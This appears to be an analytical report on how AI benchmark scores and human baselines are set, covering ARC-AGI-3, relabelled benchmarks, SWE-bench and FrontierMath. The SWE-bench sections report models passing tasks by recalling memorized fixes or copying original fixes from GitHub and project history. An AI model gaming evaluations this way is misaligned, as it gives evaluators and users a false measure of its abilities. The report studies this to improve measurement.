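At launch, the baseline was the second-best human player's action count, and a level could score at most 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules after nearly a million submissions on the public games.

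Luck was the stated reason for moving the baseline from the second-best player to the median player. On at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution. If the second-best player had happened to choose correctly, an equally good player who chose wrongly would lose much of the score. The maximum score for a level rose to 115% because test-takers could easily beat the baseline on all levels but one and still get less than 100% for the game.

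According to the blog post, the combined effect is half a percentage point for both people and models. An increase of that size would have more than doubled the best model's launch score, but it is surprisingly small for people. If six people complete a level in 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 actions, the baseline moves from 50 to 70, and the score of a player who needed 70 actions rises from 51% to 100%. ARC Prize does not show how it arrived at half a point.

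Part of the explanation may be that the new rule often selects the same person as the old one. When two or three people complete a level, the upper median is the second-best player. Only two or three people completed the last level in five of the 25 public games, so the new rule would not have changed that level's baseline, provided ARC Prize was already setting baselines level by level.

### Does the metric favour people?

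When ARC-AGI-3 launched, critics objected that ARC Prize credited people with 100% if any two of them solved a game, but scored models on efficiency, squared the result and gave the hardest levels the most weight. A model that solved every level using twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%. If it used ten times as many, it would score 1%, which readers could easily mistake for solving 1% of the games.

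ARC Prize argues in its paper that squaring separates models that understand a game from models that try moves until something works. Without it, a model that needed twice as many actions as the human baseline would still get half the credit. This is a reasonable way to measure efficiency, and the formula does not favour people, whose scores would fall just as sharply. But comparing a solvability figure for people with an RHAE score for a model can't show how far apart people and models are, and the 48% estimate is a better figure to use.

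A related objection is that the limit on actions can lower scores. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a model that needed more actions would earn at most 4% for the level. But a model stopped on level 2 also can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight. When Han and colleagues raised the limits on actions and time in one of their setups, the score rose from 47.3% to 51.7%.

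The critics also said the metric hides superhuman play, and later results support them. Using Han and colleagues' setup, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games with 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline. A model that merely matched the baseline on every level would also score 100%. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, completed every public game in fewer actions than the baseline and used 43% fewer in total. It still scored 99.2%, and reached the maximum in only 19 of the 25 games, because RHAE compares actions level by level.

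ARC Prize capped the score for each level so that one oddity could not dominate a game's score. If people need 20 actions for a level and a model finds a trick that takes two, the ratio is ten to one. The cap is reasonable, but it means that anyone interested in superhuman play has to look at the action counts, which ARC Prize now publishes alongside a score. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

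According to the same post, leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

### One model, two scores on the same day

The harness is the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. At launch, ARC Prize's policy was to use a minimal harness for official scores. It argued that people arrive at the testing centre with no strategies prepared for them, and that a score achieved with a specially built harness partly reflects the intelligence of the harness's builders. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by a team at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without that harness.

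In July 2026, OpenAI raised a different concern about the minimal harness, arguing that it made models forget. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded that reasoning after the move, keeping only the moves and brief notes. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 frames fit within that limit. The human baseline on the public games averages 94 actions per level (17,135 actions over 183 levels). A model that took that many actions would lose the record of the start of an average level before finishing it.

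Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two general settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings of this kind if they are available to all customers and were not developed for the benchmark. However, the claim in that title compares Sol's score on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private set. Han and colleagues calculate Opus 5's official score on the public games as 40.7%, slightly above Sol's 38.3%.

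ARC Prize used two harnesses when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations. On the semi-private games, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two runs used different amounts of reasoning, but with both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

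News outlets then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too, and gives Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% as the fair comparison. Astra's two scores were still in the news in late October, when EconoTimes (2026) reported them side by side.

### Which harness puts a model in the human's position?

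ARC Prize says the two harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so it is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test conditions in the most important respect, because it keeps a model's reasoning from one move to the next. Participants could also remember why they made their last move and what they planned to try next. Under the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. Participants had no paper, so notes are an advantage they lacked, but notes are a poor replacement for remembering one's own reasoning.

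Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, adding one feature at a time. The last column compares each feature with the conditions in ARC Prize's human study.

| Feature added | Score | Did people have it? |
|---|---|---|
| None (official harness, grid as text) | 13% | They saw pictures instead |
| Pictures of the grid | 47% | Yes |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 52% | Partly, with 30 minutes per game |
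| One continuous conversation | 66% | Yes, they remembered their own thoughts |
| Two files for notes, with advice on using them | 70% | No |
| A stored copy of every past frame | 94% | No |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99% | No |

Sol scored 66% in the continuous conversation with pictures, the setup most like the human one. This is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester but well below the 100% baseline. Most of the remaining gain came from the ability to look up any earlier frame exactly as it was, which no person can do from memory.

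The size of each step depends on the order in which Han and colleagues added the features. Pictures raised the score by 34 points in the minimal harness, but the complete system did about as well with text as with pictures. The text format is probably a handicap that a good harness can overcome, although ARC Prize had concluded from the Duke result that it was not holding models back. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games using short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, and people no longer had an advantage in efficiency. Some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, though, so the text versions were not exact copies.

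Harnesses that let a model run code are further from the conditions people played under. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, a model writes a program that imitates the game, then searches possible sequences of moves in that program before making any in the real game. The simulated moves don't count as actions. People also plan ahead in their heads, but not with an exhaustive search. ARC Prize tested Astra with a code-running harness too, and describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

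The human participants had never seen these games, although they got used to the format over about nine of them, and no harness can recreate that inexperience in a model. Han and colleagues can't rule out that the public games were in their models' training data, since both models came out after the games did. The semi-private games are less likely to be in training data, but developers can still train on games of the same general type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

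## Wrong answer keys in older benchmarks and SWE-bench

In ARC Prize's games, the software registers a win, and each game is known to be winnable because at least two people have won it. Most older benchmarks have neither safeguard. They rely on stored answers, often written by crowdworkers, and assume that every question has an answer. This makes a score of 95% hard to interpret, since the missing 5% could come from the model's mistakes or from errors in the benchmark.

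Developers tend to call a benchmark saturated when models reach 90% to 95% on it, attribute the remaining failures to label errors (items whose answer key is wrong), and move on to a harder test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption on fifteen benchmarks.

### Relabelling fifteen benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues define a "platinum" benchmark as one revised carefully enough that 100% is attainable. To create such benchmarks, they gave several leading models between 109 and 600 items from each existing benchmark and inspected every item that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong stored answers to sound questions and removed faulty questions.

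The key wrongly gives 2 as the answer to an arithmetic question that states you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags you have. Faulty questions were more common than wrong answers. Some contradict themselves. In one, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer then divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". Others are ambiguous, such as one that asks whether a baby in a photograph has socks on when there is no way to tell. A few are incomplete, such as one about a curve "given parametrically by the equations" that leaves out the equations.

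| Benchmark | Subject | Items | Removed | Corrected | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | Arithmetic | 159 | 9 | 0 | 5.7% |
| SingleEq | Arithmetic | 109 | 9 | 0 | 8.3% |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic | 174 | 3 | 3 | 3.4% |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10.0% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9.0% |
| MMLU | High-school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Logical Deduction | Logic | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
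| Object Counting | Logic | 200 | 9 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Navigate | Logic | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TabFact | Reading tables | 200 | 27 | 3 | 15.0% |
| HotPotQA | Reading | 250 | 66 | 6 | 28.8% |
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading | 250 | 86 | 4 | 36.0% |
| DROP | Reading | 250 | 41 | 6 | 18.8% |
| Winograd WSC | Common sense | 200 | 5 | 0 | 2.5% |
| VQA v2.0 | Photographs | 600 | 352 | All | Not comparable |

Without VQA, 336 of 3,062 items were faulty, or 11%. Programs generated the logic questions, which explains why two of those sets had no errors. The reading benchmarks were the worst, mostly because their questions are so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. SQuAD2.0 also includes deliberately unanswerable questions, and some are nonsense because a crowdworker made them by changing one word of a sensible question.

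The VQA figure overstates the number of faulty questions because the benchmark pairs similar photographs, and Vendrow and colleagues dropped both if either was ambiguous. They also had to relabel every question they kept, since the original key stores ten people's answers to each question instead of a single right one.

### Why models scored above 91% on GSM8K

If nobody could get credit for the 27 faulty GSM8K items, the highest possible score on the 300 items would be 91%, but the average model in the study scored 96.6%. On SVAMP, the same calculation gives a maximum of 90%, and the average model scored 93.7%. The paper's introduction gives an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, but its table lists 27 faulty items out of 300, which is 9%.

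The error counts before and after the revision help explain this. On GSM8K, models made an average of 10.1 errors on the original items and 5.2 on the revised set. The faulty items therefore accounted for only about five errors per model, so a typical model matched the answer key on about 22 of the 27 faulty items. On SVAMP, a typical model matched the key on about half of the 30 faulty items.

The cow question shows how this can happen. A solver who uses the figure of twenty stalls gets 22 cows in each stall and 176 in eight, while one who uses ten stalls gets 24 and 192. The question has no correct answer, but a solver who picks one of these two has a fair chance of matching the key. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, so models may have seen the answers in training. The error counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

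A test-taker who answers every question correctly but is marked wrong on all 27 faulty items would score 91%. The attainable ceiling can be well above that, because a test-taker may guess what the key contains. If a model could match 22 of the 27 faulty answers without having seen the key, the ceiling on this sample would be at least (273 + 22)/300, or 98%.

### What inspecting only the failures misses

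The counts in the table are lower bounds, except for VQA, where Vendrow and colleagues checked every label. For the other benchmarks, they inspected only items that at least one model appeared to get wrong, so they missed any wrong key that all the models matched. If each model independently matched the key on 80% of faulty items, a third of those items would go uninspected with five models (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and fewer than 1% with 24. Vendrow and colleagues used 24 model configurations, but models trained on similar text are likely to answer an ambiguous question the same way, so the share they missed was probably higher.

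They compared some of their labels with those in MMLU-Redux, for which 14 experts re-annotated part of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The two revisions agreed on 99 of the 100 items they share. On the remaining item, an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This agreement supports the method for high-school mathematics, which had few errors to find, but it is weak evidence for the reading benchmarks, where most of the errors were.

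Inspecting only the questions that models get wrong can also favour models over people. Suppose ten questions are equally debatable, and the models' answers match the key on six of them. Reviewers inspect and remove only the other four. The models' scores rise, but a person who answers the remaining six differently still loses credit for them. Inspecting a random sample of the questions that models got right would show how large this effect is.

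Removing items also changes what a benchmark tests. SQuAD2.0 added unanswerable questions to test whether a system would decline to answer, and the revised version has fewer of the badly written ones. The revised GSM8K doesn't test whether a model would notice that ten stalls in a problem have become twenty, though a user might want the model to notice.

### What the models still got wrong

Label errors accounted for only some of the remaining failures. They caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, 48% on GSM8K and 10% on Winograd WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to. No model scored perfectly on the revised versions of GSM8K, MMLU, SQuAD2.0, Winograd WSC or VQA. The most reliable model overall, OpenAI's o1 with high reasoning effort, made no errors on ten of the fifteen benchmarks and two on GSM8K.

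Most models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". They answered that "it" was the pen instead of the coffee. Checking such failures by hand also revealed patterns. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Another model, asked how many 6-seat buses would carry 4,422 pupils, correctly calculated 737 and then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

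These were the leading models of January 2025, and current models may make different mistakes. But the study shows that when models score around 95% on a benchmark, label errors can still hide real failures. The revised sets have only 100 to 274 items each, too few to show much about very high reliability. A model that makes no errors on 100 items could still have a true error rate of up to 3.7%, by the Wilson interval.

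Relabelling also gets more expensive as the questions get harder. Any careful person can check a simple arithmetic word problem, but correcting a benchmark such as FrontierMath takes professional mathematicians.

### Estimating a ceiling from a sample of labels

An evaluator who can't check every label can estimate the ceiling by checking a sample. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) does this for a dataset of 18,485 pauses from Tamil telephone calls. A detector uses up to eight seconds of speech before a pause to predict whether the speaker has finished, so that a voice assistant can reply at the right time.

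The first labels came from a rule that marked a speaker as finished if the other person started talking, and as not finished if the pause fell inside a segment of the transcript. A listener then judged 197 clips without seeing the labels and agreed with only 44.4% of the "not finished" ones. The rule's labels mostly reflected where the transcriber had started a new segment. Santhoshkumar replaced them with labels from a Gemini model that can process audio, whose labels matched the listener's judgments on 97.5% of the clips.

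In 62.3% of the test set, the rule and the Gemini model gave the same label, and the listener's judgments imply that 99.3% of those labels are right. In the other 37.7%, where they disagreed, 93.5% of the Gemini model's labels are right. Weighting each accuracy by its share of the test set gives

0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

The weights are necessary because the two groups could appear in different proportions in the listening sample and the test set. A detector that was always right would match about 97.1% of the labels. Santhoshkumar points out that a detector could score well above this only by agreeing with the labelling model's mistakes, which is possible because the detectors learned from the same model's labels.

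The estimate is rough. If we treat the 197 clips as a simple random sample with 192 agreements, the Wilson interval for the labels' accuracy runs from 94% to 99%. The listener also made mistakes. Santhoshkumar found three in clips where all seven models he tested disagreed with the listener and a second hearing showed that the models were right. Those three clips are 1.5% of the sample, about half the estimated label error of 2.9%. This check also can't reveal mistakes that the listener and the models shared. The uncertainty matters little here because the best detector scored 86.1%, well below any plausible ceiling.

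### SWE-bench: tests as the answer key

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a programming benchmark that uses automatic tests as its answer key, because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. Each task consists of a reported problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the fix. The model has to change the code so that it passes both the hidden tests that came with the original fix and older tests that check whether everything else still works.

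Developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix. A test that is too strict rejects correct solutions and can lower the highest attainable score, while one that is too weak accepts incorrect solutions, which raises scores without affecting that ceiling. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks for such problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard programming benchmark.

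In February 2026, OpenAI published a new audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. In one case, the original fix resolved three reported problems in a mathematical function and the tests covered all three, but the task description included only one. Another 5.1% of the audited tasks had other flaws.

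The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the ceiling would be 83.6%, slightly above the best reported score at the time, 80.9%. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 struggled with. The 16.4% is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362.

A later estimate is higher. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether the tests would reject a reasonable correct solution. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). On tasks that people had already classified, the pair caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The sound tasks were clear cases, so the pair may make more mistakes on borderline ones.

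### A score of 80.3% with 30% of tasks broken

OpenAI's February post recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken. The best score had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that were sound by OpenAI's estimate.

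A broad definition of "broken" explains part of this. It includes tasks whose tests are too weak, and a model can pass those easily.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Ceiling if nobody can pass a broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks broken mainly by weak tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Ceiling if those tasks can be passed | 76.7% | 75.3% |

A score of 80.3% is still 4 to 5 points too high. It corresponds to 587 solved tasks, so even a model that solved every sound task and every task with weak tests must also have passed 26 to 36 of the remaining 170 to 180 tasks, which were thought to reject correct solutions or mislead the model. That is at least 15% to 20% of them. A model that failed some sound tasks must have passed more.

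The results of other audits also depend heavily on how a flawed task is defined. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI's February audit, reviewed 100 random tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One test requires a wrong solution because the original developers wrote an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of", and the test still depends on that behaviour. A commenter who reported auditing the whole benchmark considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%.

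### Guessing what the tests want

A task can be passable even if its tests are too strict. If a test requires one of two equally sensible choices, a good programmer has an even chance of picking the right one, and existing code in the project may suggest which it is. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks where both of their judging models correctly identified a choice that the description left open, such as the exact wording of an error message. Nearly all the leading systems still passed these tasks.

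Such cases are the exception. The top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. The gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty, so it isn't explained by hard tasks being flagged more often. A model that solved 31% of the strict tasks on SWE-Bench Pro and 88% of the sound ones would score about 74%. The best model should do better than an average of 30 systems, so good guesses could account for much of the difference between 74% and 80.3%.

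Aggarwal and Hu checked whether strict tests were rejecting correct work by having Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and then retesting 2,186 failed solutions. With the loosened tests, 61% passed. One flagged task is to keep a date selector from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, and its test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A solution that returns the entered values avoids the crash but fails the test.

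Loosening any test lets more solutions pass, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed solutions then passed. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on how many of the failed solutions were correct. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so its results do not independently confirm the flags. If all the solutions that passed were correct, the top 30 systems would each gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks.

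### Remembering or looking up the fix

A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even the strictest test. There is strong evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software, which is in the release notes.

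OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a task from its ID number alone. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tried to measure how common such recall is by asking models about tasks before they could see the code. For every model tested, more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks showed signs of leaked data. These signs included recalling which files the fix affected, though a model could sometimes infer that from the task description. Models recalled the content of the fix or its tests for more than 18% of tasks, which is much harder to explain without memory.

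According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that it screened SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for memorized tasks and excluded those tasks from the headline scores.

Memorization seems to matter less on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI's February check found fewer and milder cases and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But some models could look up the fix in the project history that came with the code, which included later changes. Models with internet access could also find it on GitHub, where the projects are hosted. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the project history.

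In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one leading model had copied the original fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of these tasks. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark, which would be enough to raise a score from 65.9% to above 80.3%. The model that scored 80.3% may not have copied any fixes, though, and models differ in how often they do. When Dan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 open internet access, only 5% of its runs contacted a site that hosts code.

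Another group's revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocked such sites and hid leftover test files. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes then became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Random variation between runs should change results about equally in both directions, so most of those 186 passes had probably depended on leaked material.

On SWE-bench Verified, memory is the best-supported explanation for models passing tasks that should be nearly impossible. On SWE-Bench Pro, the broad definition of "broken" accounts for part of the excess, and copying and guessing could each account for the rest. No audit shows which of the broken tasks the model that scored 80.3% passed, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

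Weak tests also raise scores by letting wrong solutions pass. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that two earlier studies of SWE-bench traced many passes to leaked solutions or weak tests, and that success rates fell by more than half once these were filtered out. Aggarwal and Hu report that another group's stricter tests rejected about 20% of the passing solutions from the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Some systems may therefore have scored too high on weak tests and too low on strict ones, and the net effect on their total scores is unknown.

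### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, published a repaired version in October 2026. AI agents first looked for problems. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that the final round of audits had flagged. The new version keeps 642 of the 731 tasks, 391 of them repaired.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark. Of these, 403 had defects that could cause correct solutions to fail, and 56 had defects that made the task too easy. Not all 480 were impossible, so the defects did not limit models to a maximum score of 34%. For 223 of them, only the grading files needed changes, for instance so that a faulty test elsewhere in the project could no longer fail a correct solution.

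When a test required something the description left out, the engineers added it to the description and kept the test. In one task, a program had to report the name of an application whose name it couldn't read. The description suggested "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No system had solved the task, but after the engineers added a sentence about dropping the suffix, all five systems shown in an illustration of the repair solved it. The engineers removed a task if its test could be passed only by copying the original programmer's design, because describing the design would have given away the solution.

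For each edited description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix wrote a solution from the new text. Dan and colleagues kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This solvability criterion is like the one for the ARC-AGI puzzles, but with one professional instead of two members of the public. The added details make some tasks easier, since a programmer no longer has to work out what the project's developers would have wanted.

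With internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark (99.4%), and every task was solved by at least one tested system, so the ceiling appears to be close to 100%. Some passes may still depend on memory, because the fixes are older than the models and a model could have seen them in training. The 99.4% also can't be compared directly with the earlier 80.3%, because the tasks, the grading and the internet access all changed. The second engineers' solutions show that a person can do each of the tasks with an edited description, but not how many of the 642 a typical engineer would solve.

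## Experts on FrontierMath and the Virology Capabilities Test

An experienced programmer can usually understand an unfamiliar project, so a second engineer could check the edited tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Research mathematics is more specialized, and a number theorist may not know how to begin a problem in topology. Since nobody can take a test of the whole subject as an expert, any "expert score" on such a test combines several people's work and depends on how the evaluator combines it.

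Suppose a test draws equally on three fields, and three specialists each get 70% right in their own field and 20% in the other two. If all three answer every question, each scores 37%. If each answers only the questions from their own field, their average is 70%. The panel union, the share of questions that at least one of them solves, is about 81% if their successes are independent. A model that scores 50% in every field would outscore each specialist on the whole test but score lower than each one in that specialist's own field.

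### Eight teams at MIT

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians and released in November 2024. Each answer is a number, a formula or a similar object that a program can compare with the answer key, so nobody has to grade a proof. The base set has three tiers, from hard undergraduate work to early research.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT that was meant to provide a human baseline. The contest took place on 30 March 2025, according to Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath competition*. About forty people competed in eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Participants could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team.

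Participants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example through a PhD or a very strong undergraduate competition record. Most teams were about half undergraduates and half subject experts, defined as people who had or were working towards a graduate degree in their preferred field. Seven problems were general enough for a strong undergraduate to attempt. The other 16 came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had experts in all four.

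Epoch AI chose problems that needed little background or suited the participants, because it wanted to compare reasoning. A random selection would have covered many more fields and mostly shown that models know more mathematics than any one person.

Each team solved three to six of the 23 problems (13% to 26%), and the average was 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, solved five (22%). Together, the eight teams solved eight different problems, so the panel union was 35%, and o4-mini solved none that all the teams had missed. With only 23 problems, the Wilson interval for o4-mini's score runs from 10% to 42%, so the contest can't show whether the model was better or worse than the average team.

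The average team's score is probably too low as an expert baseline, because every team lacked some expertise. Counting every problem that at least one team solved probably gives too high a baseline, since the eight teams together had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. Epoch AI estimates human performance on these problems at 20% to 30%, between the two scores.

The missing expertise mattered a great deal. Between them, the teams solved six of the eight problems that needed only an undergraduate background, but only two of the other 15, although about half of the forty participants counted as experts.

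### Adjusting the score to the full benchmark

The contest had a different mix of problems from the full benchmark. Tier 3, the hardest, made up 70% of the contest and 40% of the benchmark. Epoch AI therefore calculated a separate score for each tier and weighted it by that tier's share of the benchmark:

adjusted score = 0.2 × Tier 1 score + 0.4 × Tier 2 score + 0.4 × Tier 3 score

| | Contest score | Adjusted score |
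|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | About 30% |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 22% | About 37% |

Epoch AI concluded from these figures that the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath is between 30% and 50%. But the adjustment may overstate performance. It predicts a score of about 37% for o4-mini on the full benchmark, while the model's measured score was 19% (last row of the table). Epoch AI suspects that the contest's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than usual for those tiers. If the adjustment overstated human performance by the same factor, the 30% and 52% would become about 15% and 27%, though the adjustment could have affected people and the model differently.

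The adjusted score also depends heavily on the contest's only three Tier 2 problems, which determine 40% of it, or 13 points each. A Tier 3 problem is worth 2.5 points. If the teams had collectively solved one fewer Tier 2 problem, the adjusted panel union would have fallen from 52% to 39%.

### Time, search and the prize rules

A team of five had a combined 22.5 hours of working time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. At two hours per problem, a team that divided the work perfectly would finish 11 of the 23 problems and score 48%. Some contest problems took less than two hours, but the time limit could still have kept even an excellent team far below 100%.

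The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time, and points to research on machine-learning tasks in which people kept improving after models had stopped.

Participants could look up definitions and theorems online, but not the answers, because the problems were unpublished. Internet access probably raised their scores, but no team worked without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The ban on generative AI kept models' work out of the human score.

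The prize rules may have lowered the percentages. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem and one for a general problem, plus one point for each of the five categories in which they solved something. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400. A team choosing between a general problem with a 60% chance of success and an advanced one with a 40% chance would expect more points from the advanced problem (0.8 against 0.6) but would expect to solve fewer problems. The published scores count every problem equally.

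### A low expert average and a high ceiling

Although o4-mini beat the average team, it failed 18 of the 23 problems. The teams' average of 19% shows how hard the problems were for these people in one afternoon, not the highest score attainable.

Later scores show that a model level with teams of mathematicians in early 2025 was still far from the top of the scale. The best single run had reached 29% by October 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1 to 3. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% for Claude Fable 5 on a corrected version of those tiers. Some of the later gain came from correcting the benchmark.

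### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, says that OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked each one. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June.

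| | Original | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Of the 350 FrontierMath problems, 147 (42%) had errors. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted every problem, so expert vetting doesn't guarantee a correct answer key.

An error in a problem does not always make its stored answer wrong. But if a third of the problems had stored answers that nobody could match, the ceiling on the old version was about 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would be about three-quarters of that.

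The errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of what models could do with many attempts. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once across all runs. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 32 times to see how far that share could rise, and published its conclusion as *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. If a third of the problems had answers that no correct solution could match, even a perfect solver would have solved only about 67%, so errors in the answer key may explain part of the models' apparent limit.

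The MIT contest used problems from the uncorrected set. If they were typical, seven or eight of the 23 had fatal errors. If no one could match the answer key on eight of them, the average team's 4.4 correct answers would be 29% of the 15 sound problems, and the model's five would be 33%. The human baseline would be about 1.5 times as high, but the comparison between people and the model would hardly change because both were scored against the same key.

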